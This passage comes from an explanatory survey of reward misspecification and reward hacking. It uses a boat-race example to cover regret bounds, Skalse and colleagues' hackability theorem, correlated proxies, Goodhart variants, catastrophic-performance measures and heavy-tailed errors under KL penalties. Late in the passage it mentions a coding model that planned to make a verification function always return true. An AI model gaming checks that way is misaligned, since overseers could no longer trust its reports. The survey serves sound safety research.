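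This freedom becomes a problem when a program has to infer R* by watching someone behave optimally. If an expert always finishes at once and γ = 0.9, the program cannot determine whether a lap is worth 0 or 0.99 points, because both values explain the expert's behaviour. Either value gives an optimiser the same best policy in that environment. But if engineers later raise γ to 0.95, a reward of 0.99 per lap makes circling worth 19.8, and the boat circles instead of finishing.

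Two equivalent rewards can also stop being equivalent when the environment changes. Rewards are equivalent in a given environment if each action has the same *average* reward under both. A lap that earns 4 points or nothing, depending on which of two equally likely states follows, is as good as one that always earns 2. The reward for an outcome that can't happen has no effect. If the boat cannot sink in the simulator, a learned reward can assign 1,000 points to sinking without changing anything until someone uses it on a boat that can sink. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if a learning method can find only the average reward of each action in its training environment, the reward it learns could take any value for actions whose consequences are different elsewhere.

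Requiring two rewards to rank *all* policies in the same order is much stricter than requiring them to share the same best policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two rewards rank all policies the same way only if one can be turned into the other through positive scaling, potential-based shaping and changes that keep every action's average reward the same.

### How much a wrong reward can cost

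Usually nobody can check whether two sets of optimal policies overlap, because nobody has R*. But designers may be willing to assume that R̂ is never off by more than some amount ε, for any action in any state. This limits the regret. Call the best policy for R* π* and the best policy for R̂ π̂. We can split the regret into three differences:

regret = [true return of π* − specified return of π*]
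 + [specified return of π* − specified return of π̂]
 + [specified return of π̂ − true return of π̂].

For the boat with γ = 0.9, these are (10 − 10) + (10 − 20) + (20 − 0) = 10.

The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for R̂. Each of the others compares the same policy's return under two rewards that differ by at most ε at each step. A policy's visit counts add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so neither difference can exceed ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

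regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

*Model approximation* generalizes the step from per-action errors to a policy's return by also allowing for errors in the predicted consequences of each action.

For the boat, ε is 2 and the limit is 40, four times the actual regret. In other cases the regret reaches the limit. Suppose a boat must choose between two endless circuits. The designers value a lap of the northern one at 2 points and a lap of the southern one at 0, but R̂ gives 1 point for each. Then ε is 1 and the circuits are tied under R̂. If the optimiser chooses the southern one, the designers lose 2 points at every step, or 20 in total with γ = 0.9, which is exactly 2ε/(1 − γ). We therefore can't lower the limit without assuming more about the errors.

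Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), the guarantee requires more accurate rewards over longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, a designer who wants to guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point must specify every reward to within 0.005 of its true value.

The limit can also be far too pessimistic, because ε depends on differences that have no effect on the optimum. If R̂ were exactly 100 times R*, ε could be enormous even though the regret would be zero. Ordinary measures of the distance between two reward functions have this problem too. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, multiplying R* by a tiny positive number gives one reward, and multiplying it by minus that number gives a nearly identical reward that ranks policies in the opposite order. The limit still holds, since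 all policies have nearly the same return under these rewards, but a policy that is optimal for one is the worst possible for the other.

They solve this by standardising both rewards before comparing them. One of their methods picks any fixed policy, computes its expected return from each state, V(s), and replaces each reward R with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′). This removes any potential-based shaping. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them.

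We can do this for the boat, using "circle forever" as the fixed policy. R* becomes 10 for finishing and 0 for circling, or (1, 0) after scaling. With γ = 0.7, R̂ becomes (3.3, 0), which also scales to (1, 0), so the distance is 0. With γ = 0.8, R̂ becomes (0, 0) and the distance is 1. With γ = 0.9, it becomes (−10, 0), which scales to (−1, 0), and the distance is 2, the largest possible. An ordinary comparison of the original rewards would give a distance of 2 in all three cases. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that distances of this kind bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some choice of policy would have high regret.

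### Why a small average error is not enough

The limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) applies only when R̂ is accurate for every action in every state. Developers who train a reward model measure its average error on a set of examples, which is a weaker test. Suppose they collect their examples from boats that almost always race as intended, and only one recorded action in a thousand is a lap. A reward model that is exactly right about finishing and 2 points too high for laps has an average error of 0.002 points. With γ = 0.9, the best policy for this model is to circle forever, and the regret is 10, the whole value of the race. If only one action in a million were a lap, the average error would be 0.000002 and the regret would still be 10.

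The same construction works in general. If a bad policy relies on actions that are rare in the data, raising the reward for those actions enough will make the policy optimal. This raises the average error only by the size of the increase times the actions' share of the data. So for any average error above zero, there are data sets and reward models for which the regret is as large as the environment allows. More examples from the same source won't necessarily help, because laps will be just as rare among them.

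The average error does limit the regret if the data cover every action in every state. If each action in each state makes up at least a share d of the examples and the average error is e, the error for any one action is at most e/d. The regret is then at most 2e/(d(1 − γ)). For the boat, with d = 0.001 and e = 0.002, this limit is 40 points, which is too high to be useful because the race is worth only 10. To guarantee a regret below 1 point, the developers would need an average error below 0.00005.

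This guarantee is of no practical use for language models. If we treat a prompt as the state and a complete answer as the action, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different answers of 100 words. Almost none of them can appear in any data set, so d is effectively zero. In practice, reward models generalise from the answers in their training data to similar ones. They may do this well, but low error on the training data alone can't prove it.

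According to the three-part formula for regret, errors in R̂ do damage only when they undervalue what the best true policy does or overvalue what the best specified policy does. Developers can often record something close to the best true policy by watching experts, but they can't record the best specified policy in advance because they don't know what it is until they have optimised R̂. For the same reason, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues consider accuracy on a test set an unsatisfactory check of a learned reward.

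One remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes, as OpenAI and DeepMind did when they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. If the boat starts to circle, people mark it down, which corrects the reward model where correction is needed. But these corrections cover only the behaviour of the policy being trained. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can look good when researchers judge it by the policy that trained alongside it, yet fail to train a new policy from scratch. This is probably because the new policy tries things that the old one never did or had stopped doing, for which the reward model has had little or no correction.

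## When a gain in the specified reward can lower the true objective

Training often falls short of the best policy for the specified reward, sometimes far short. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulation of a running robot. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling policy that scored so far above earlier ones that it broke the simulator, which means the earlier policies must have been far from optimal. Designers therefore also need to know how the specified reward and the true objective rank suboptimal policies.

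### Rewards that agree only about the best policy

In the boat race with γ = 0.7, finishing earns 10 specified points and a lap earns 2. We can add a third action, returning to harbour, which ends the episode. It earns 0 specified points, but the designers value it at 1 because they get an undamaged boat back.

| Policy | Specified return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 10 |
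| Circle forever | 6.7 | 0 |
| Return to harbour at once | 0 | 1 |

Finishing at once is still the only optimal policy for both rewards. But suppose the learning program has not yet found the finish line. At first it returns to harbour, and then it discovers circling. Its specified return rises from 0 to 6.7 while its true return falls from 1 to 0. If training ended there, the designers would have been better off with the earlier policy, but they could not have known this from the score.

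Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as opposite orders, so a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any true objective, although it is useless for training. The definition assumes nothing about the order in which training tries policies, because the researchers think that optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is too poorly understood to predict that order.

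In their first example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the designers value each room at 1 point, but R̂ gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable because the robot can only score higher under R̂ by gaining at least 1 point from the attic and bedroom, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 true point, which can at most cancel that gain. If R̂ rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the specified total from 0 to 1 but lowers the true total from 2 to 1.

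Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe if the differences are small enough. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are truly worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen, which is truly worth 3. As a rough guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers can leave out details if they matter less in total than any single detail that is kept. They found no simple rule that covers every case, so someone would have to compare all the sets of rooms.

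An unhackable reward can still have an optimal policy that is not optimal for the true objective. With the specified rewards 1, 1 and 0, a robot that skips the kitchen gets the top score of 2 but loses one of the three true points. This pair of rewards fails the inclusion condition, argmax J(R̂) ⊆ argmax J(R*), which requires every policy that is optimal for the specified reward to be optimal for the true one. The boat with a harbour satisfies that condition. Unhackability requires that no change of policy raises the specified reward while lowering the true one, and neither condition guarantees the other.

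### Why only an equivalent reward is safe across all policies

The cleaning robot's eight policies are deterministic. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the rewards 1, 1 and 0 become hackable. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, earning an average of 0.5 specified points and 1.5 true points. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, its average specified total rises to 0.6 and its average true total falls to 0.6.

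Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. They call a reward *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same return, and call two rewards *equivalent* if they rank the policies the same way. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, such as the set of all policies. This means the set includes some policy that takes every action with positive probability, along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. On any such set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. The paper's abstract says that one of the rewards must be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards, as it must, since any reward is unhackable with respect to itself.

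The proof relies on visit counts. A policy's action probabilities determine its visit counts. For policies that visit every state, the visit counts also determine the action probabilities, because the probability of an action in a state is the action's visit count there divided by the state's total. A small region of these policies therefore corresponds to a small region of visit counts with the full |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

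J₁ is linear in visit counts, so the policies with the same J₁ as a given policy inside that region form a flat slice through it, which is a line if the region has two dimensions and a plane if it has three. The policies with the same J₂ also form a flat slice through the given policy. If the two slices differ, they cross and cut the region into four wedges. In one of these wedges, J₁ is higher than at the given policy and J₂ is lower, so the pair is hackable.

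The two slices therefore coincide in an unhackable pair. Linearity makes all of a reward's slices parallel, so the two rewards' slices must also coincide outside the small region. This means that any two policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other. Both returns must also increase in the same direction across the slices, since otherwise every gain in one would be a loss in the other. The two rewards therefore rank all the policies identically.

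*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result by comparing the gradients of the two returns. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the action probabilities raises that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

For the boat, this requirement allows only one lap reward. The designers value finishing at 10, harbour at 1 and circling forever at 0, so they are indifferent between returning to harbour and a gamble that finishes with probability 0.1 and otherwise circles forever. Under an equivalent R̂, these two options must also have equal expected value. If R̂ gives 10 points for finishing and 0 for harbour, circling forever must be worth −1.11, which requires a reward of exactly −1/3 per lap.

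| What the designers want to ensure (γ = 0.7) | Specified reward per lap |
|---|---|
| Finishing at once is the only best policy | Below 3 |
| No reversals among the three deterministic policies | 0 or less |
| No reversals among all policies | Exactly −1/3 |

### Restricting the set of policies

Reversals can occur even among the good policies that remain after a competent learning program discards the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem applies to the set of all policies whose specified return is within some fixed distance of the maximum, however small that distance is. It also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. The theorem covers both sets because each contains an open subset.

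Suppose again that each lap earns 2 points. One boat returns to harbour with probability 1% and otherwise finishes. Its specified return is 9.90 and its true return is 9.91. A second boat circles with probability 4% at each step and otherwise finishes. Its specified return is 9.96 and its true return is 9.88. Both policies are nearly deterministic and within 0.1 points of the maximum, but the second has a higher specified return and a lower true return than the first.

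The restriction does limit the damage. In this example, the designers lose at most 3 true points for each specified point by which a policy falls short of the maximum, so they lose at most 0.3 true points with a boat within 0.1 specified points of the maximum. The pair is still hackable, but a reversal among these policies matters far less than the one between harbour and circling.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, which contain no open subsets. For any true objective, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Somewhere on the path, two policies must swap places in the ranking, and they must tie before they swap. At the first such tie, no pair of policies has yet reversed order. A lap reward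 of 0 is such a reward for the three deterministic boat policies, because it makes circling and harbour tie.

The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, any return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or exact opposites. The boat without a harbour is an example because its policies form a line segment. The specified reward ranks finishing, tossing a coin and circling in the true order when γ = 0.7 and in the reverse order when γ = 0.9, and gives all three the same return when γ = 0.8. The correction is minor because one policy off the line is enough to make the theorem hold.

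The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable reward exists, and the designers' own reward may not be one. Two points per lap is hackable even on the three deterministic policies. A reward that is unhackable on a finite set of policies can also become hackable once the boat is allowed to choose actions at random. With 0 points per lap, returning to harbour earns 0 specified points and 1 true point. A boat that finishes with a probability of 1.6% at each step and otherwise circles earns about 0.5 specified points and 0.5 true points. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the specified return by about half a point and lowers the true return by the same amount. Training that adjusts action probabilities continuously can pass through policies like the second, so the result for finite sets offers little protection during such training.

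Skalse and colleagues also study unhackable rewards that they call *simplifications*. A simplification turns at least one of the true objective's strict preferences into a tie, but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. The lap reward of 0 is a simplification for the three deterministic boat policies. The cleaning rewards 1, 1 and 0 are not a simplification of 1, 1 and 1, because they break the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

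Simplifying a reward by turning one preference into a tie often forces other comparisons to change. Suppose a cleaning reward gives the same total with or without a clean attic when the other two rooms are clean. It must then give the attic 0 points, so cleaning the attic makes no difference to the total in any other case either. In a small world with two states and two actions, the researchers found that any reward that gives three of the four deterministic policies the same value also gives the fourth that value.

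### Objections to the definition

Almost every specified reward is hackable by this definition, so the label hardly helps designers choose between rewards. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. They add that a hackable pair may never lead to hacking, although an unhackable pair rules it out.

They think the main problem is that the definition is symmetric. A hackable pair requires one policy with a low specified return and a high true return, but training may never visit that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a reward that ranks clean dishes above solving climate change does no harm. Simple policies of this kind, such as the boat returning to harbour, matter more because training may pass through them early.

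Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. They are right about hackability, since a learned reward will almost never rank every policy correctly. But the theorem alone does not show that hackable rewards are unsafe to optimise. A perfect optimiser would finish the race with any lap reward below 3, although all but one of those lap rewards are hackable. Their advice to train with learned rewards only in a controlled setting, and to test the policy before deployment, is sensible either way.

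They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the first idea for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent wrongly predicts the consequences of its actions. It counts a reversal only if the predictions favour one policy by more than ε and the facts favour the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each prediction assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong states, no such reversal can occur when

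1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this covers any γ below 0.9.

If we allow the same tolerance for the boat's two rewards, the pair remains hackable until ε reaches 3.7 points, more than a third of the value of the race. The largest disagreement is between circling forever, which has returns of 6.7 and 0, and a policy that finishes with probability 0.3 and otherwise goes back to harbour, which has returns of 3.0 and 3.7. So this pair isn't hackable merely because the definition is strict.

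Another way to relax the definition is to apply it to fewer policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) apply it to only two, the optimal policy for the specified reward and a reference policy the designers already have. The optimal policy's specified return is always at least as high as the reference policy's, so the rewards are hackable only if the optimal policy has a strictly higher specified return and a lower true return. Their method repeatedly corrects a hand-written reward using people's comparisons of how the two policies behave. They prove that once the optimised policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that people make no errors in their comparisons.

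### Comparing the optimum with a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. Optimising −R* lowers the true return, but they don't count it as reward hacking because −R* was never a reasonable substitute for the true objective. To exclude such rewards, they require R̂ and R* to have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. R̂ is then hackable if some optimal policy for R̂ has a lower true return than the reference policy.

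Suppose the reference policy for the boat is a novice crew that chooses each of the three actions with equal probability. With γ = 0.7, the crew's specified return is 5.2 and its true return is 4.8. If time after the race is worth 0 under both rewards, r is about 0.97. The best policy for R̂ finishes the race and has a true return of 10, so R̂ is not hackable in this sense, although the pair is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

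With γ = 0.9, r is still about 0.97, but the best policy for R̂ circles forever. Its true return is 0, compared with 5.2 for the crew, so both definitions count R̂ as hackable. Since r is nearly the same in both cases, we cannot tell from a high correlation under the reference policy whether the best policy for R̂ is good or worthless.

Whether R̂ counts as hackable also depends on how the crew behaves. If the crew never finished and chose only between circling and harbour, the correlation would be negative, because R̂ rewards circling more and the designers prefer harbour. R̂ would then not count as a proxy, so the definition of hackability would not apply to it.

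The correlation is still useful, because it limits how much true return a change of policy can cost. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(specified gain)/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

We measure gains relative to the reference policy and multiply every return by 1 − γ to turn it into an average per step. The standard deviations of the true and specified rewards under the reference policy are σ and σ̂. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the reference policy's. To compute it, we divide the new policy's share of visits to each action in each state by the reference policy's share, average these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

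We can apply this to the novice crew with γ = 0.7. If the boat switches to finishing at once, χ² is 0.5, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 3.0 true points; the actual gain is 5.2. If it switches to circling forever, the specified return also rises, from 5.2 to 6.7, but χ² is 6.7 and the formula allows a true loss of up to 5.5 points; the actual loss is 4.8. An engineer could therefore accept the first change and be wary of the second without knowing the true return of either new policy, but would need some measurement of the true reward under the reference policy to estimate r.

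This definition depends only on a reward's optimal policies, so it doesn't account for the risk that training will stop before reaching one. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that reward hacking *occurs* whenever a policy trained on R̂ does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. By that standard, if training with γ = 0.7 stopped at circling, reward hacking would have occurred even though the reward is not hackable.

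### A true return that rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues use the term "Goodharting" to describe how the true return changes throughout optimisation, not just where it ends up. Whether the true return rises and then falls depends on both the rewards and where optimisation starts.

Suppose an engineer draws n plans for the boat at random and keeps the one with the highest specified return. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. The table gives the average true return of the plan the engineer keeps.

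| γ | Chance of drawing finish / circle / harbour | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 8 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15% / 5% / 80% | 2.3 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 15% / 5% / 80% | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | One third each | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 1% / 39% / 60% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The true return rises and then falls only in the second row. With γ = 0.9, circling has the highest specified return but is rare among the draws, so a moderate n mostly replaces harbour with finishing, and a large n replaces finishing with circling. When all three plans are equally common, the true return falls from the start. This is worse for the designers, since selection never helps them, but it does not count as Goodharting because the true return never rises first.

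In the last row, the two rewards agree on the best plan, but finishing is so rare that selection at first replaces harbour with circling. An engineer who stopped at n = 3 would do worse than one who accepted the first plan drawn. The definition of a hackable pair covers this danger, which a test of the optimal policy alone would miss.

Wahi points out that an imperfect reward can produce any of these four shapes, so imperfection alone does not imply a rise and fall.

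*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies three ways of choosing among a language model's outputs and proves that, as selection becomes stronger, the expected true reward has at most one peak. A developer could therefore stop increasing the strength of selection at the peak. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the peak, which needs a one-time calibration on a sample of true rewards.

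### How bad the result is

A policy can do slightly worse than a reference policy without doing much harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not distinguish a small shortfall from an enormous one. The reference policy might also be so good that a somewhat worse policy is still beneficial. They also object to hackable pairs because the label does not indicate whether the trained policy helps or harms anyone.

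They measure performance on a scale between two values. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the true return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designers want. Formally, the sequence is statistically independent of the true reward and comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, a true return V is η-catastrophic if

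V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

With η = 0, this requires only that the agent do no better than the baseline, while with η = 1 it requires that the agent lose the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary state of the world.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid. One random square is the best place and another is the worst, and the rewards around each fade with distance. The designers do not yet know where these squares are, so all the values are averages over the possibilities. Human activity has already brought the world near the best square and continues to move it closer if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a position chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to be near one as the other. An agent with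 an expected return of 3.9 or less would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would intuitively call such a loss on a grid a catastrophe, so they also discuss the building game Minecraft. A Python program whose essential part is only 12 symbols long can describe a world of randomly chosen blocks, and other very short programs can describe a world filled with air. Such a program almost certainly could not describe a city the designer wants, so replacing the city with its output would destroy everything people had built. It also could not describe the city the designer would hate most, so the orthogonal value is far better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues consider the worst case a poor yardstick because they are concerned with agents that are indifferent to human wishes, not malicious.

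To apply this to the boat, we have to choose the two values, so suppose that without the agent the novice crew would sail the boat, and that a boat whose movements are unrelated to the designers' wishes is worth 0. Circling forever is then 1-catastrophic for either γ. With γ = 0.7, returning to harbour has an η of 0.79, because it loses 3.8 of the crew's 4.8 points. Finishing at once is above the baseline.

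These ratings depend on the baseline. If the boat would otherwise stay in harbour, and staying there is worth 1 point, circling forever is still 1-catastrophic, although the designers now lose only that point. The scale measures the share of the existing benefit that an agent destroys, so a high rating indicates a catastrophe only where that benefit is large. The rating also doesn't depend on what caused the loss, so a broken rudder could get the same rating as a bad reward.

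The criteria give different verdicts on the boat with 2 points per lap:

| Criterion | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards have different best policies | No | Yes |
| The pair is hackable (Skalse and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| The reward is hackable relative to the novice crew (Laidlaw and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| True return rises, then falls, as n grows (Karwowski and colleagues) | No | For some starting points |
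| The best policy is catastrophic (Marklund and colleagues) | No | Yes, with η = 1 |

With γ = 0.7, only the definition of a hackable pair flags the reward. The warning is correct if training stops at a policy that circles, but false if training reaches a policy that goes to the finish. The definition flags every lap reward except −1/3, so designers who used it alone would have to reject almost every reward that would have worked.

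## Why selecting harder on an imperfect score widens the gap

When an engineer draws n plans for the boat and keeps the one with the highest specified return, increasing n can raise the true return, lower it, or raise it and then lower it. Mathematical work usually leaves out states and actions and treats each plan, policy or answer as one option with a *score* (its return under the specified reward) and a *true value* (its return under the true objective). The error is the score minus the true value. The effect of strong selection depends mostly on how often large errors occur and which options have them.

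### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a measure and a goal.

In the *regressional* case, selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional in ability than in height.

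In the *extremal* case, selection reaches a region where the usual relation no longer holds. Wind speed varies with altitude differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who fitted a rule to low altitudes and used it to find the windiest altitude could choose one where the rule fails.

In the *causal* case, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything more.

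In the *adversarial* case, other people or systems with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story they treat as possibly untrue: British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

A single feature can mislead a reward model in more than one of these ways. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better only up to a point, a reward model trained mostly on short ones may learn that longer is always better, which is an extremal error. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may make a causal error and reward length itself, so a policy can pad its answers without adding information. They reserve the adversarial case for a policy that actively manipulates its reward, and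 thought their own models were too weak to do that. OpenAI's later coding model, which planned to make a verification function always return true, seems to be such a case.

The four categories describe causes, but predicting whether selection will reduce true value, and by how much, requires assumptions about the size and distribution of the errors.

### Independent, normal errors

Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error that is independent of V. Suppose also that V and X each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an option scores u, V and X must add up to u. Since they have the same distribution, each contributes the same amount on average, so

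E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Gao and colleagues prove the general version:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction at the end is the share of an unusually high score that comes from the true value. If the error's variance is four times the true value's variance, that share is one fifth.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The score here has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 4.58, and the option with the highest score has an average true value of 2.29.

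| Number of options, n | Score of the option kept | Its true value | Highest true value among the n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As n grows from 10 to a million, the gap between the highest score and the true value behind it grows from 1.1 to 3.4, but that true value rises too. An engineer who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the true value, but is still right to pick the highest score. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate. Here that means halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

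The formula is exact if V and X are both normal, and nearly exact if V is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. In either case, the true value must rise with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it rose and then fell, so at least one assumption must have failed. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors.

### How large errors change the result

As n grows, selection depends on a smaller part of the range of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. If a fault affects only the top fraction δ of scores, it makes little difference until n approaches 1/δ. Like the boat's rarely recorded laps, such a fault barely affects a reward model's average error. The effect of selecting harder depends instead on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly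 errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each answer's score is its true value plus an independent error with probability density p. A good answer scores s if its error is s − 1, and a bad answer scores s if its error is s. The odds that an answer with score s is good are therefore p(s − 1) to p(s).

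| Score | Chance the answer is good: normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is almost proof of a good answer. With Laplace errors, each extra point of error is 2.7 times rarer than the last, whatever the error's size, so all high scores give the same odds that the answer is good. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

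Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur whenever the true value has an upper and a lower limit. As selection gets stronger, the selected option's true value approaches the maximum if the errors are normal and levels off if they are Laplace. If the errors have heavier tails, it returns to the average of an option picked at random.

True value may not start to fall until n is large. In simulations with n up to 512, it rose and then fell for t distributions with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. An engineer who sees steady improvement up to some n therefore can't be certain that it will continue at larger n.

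El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look instead at the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation vanishes, so further selection is useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative, so further selection does harm. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks very slowly. In the example with two standard normal variables, it is 0.71 among all options and still about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. The correlation becomes negative if the true value is bounded and the errors follow a power law, so that their probability falls only as a power of their size.

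El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that, if the overall correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is too cautious in some cases because the tail of the true value also matters. If both tails follow power laws and the true value's tail is thicker, the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stronger. Even in an example where the error's tail was thicker, harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million, while the rule's recommended limit was one in 256.

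### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train language models on a reward model usually try to limit such damage with a KL penalty. Instead of the expected score alone, they maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and β sets how much the developers penalise the policy for moving away from it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, which they define as having a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If true value is not itself heavy-tailed, such a policy's true value is close to the reference policy's, and the difference disappears as the divergence approaches zero.

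The proof uses a policy that produces very high scores more often than the reference policy does, though still rarely. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. A score above 10,000 comes up once in a trillion outputs, and such scores average 15,000. A new policy produces them once in a thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before, so 99.9% of its outputs are of the same quality. Its average score is about 16.5, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same 15 points and the divergence is only 0.0003. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.2.

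The theorem proves that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score highly. Under a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would keep growing, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. Under a cap, the most efficient way to raise the score is to make the rare hacks more extreme, and true value would probably end up near its starting level. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a bad output can also delay training by keeping the policy near it for a while, if its score is above the policy's current average but below the score of the best output.

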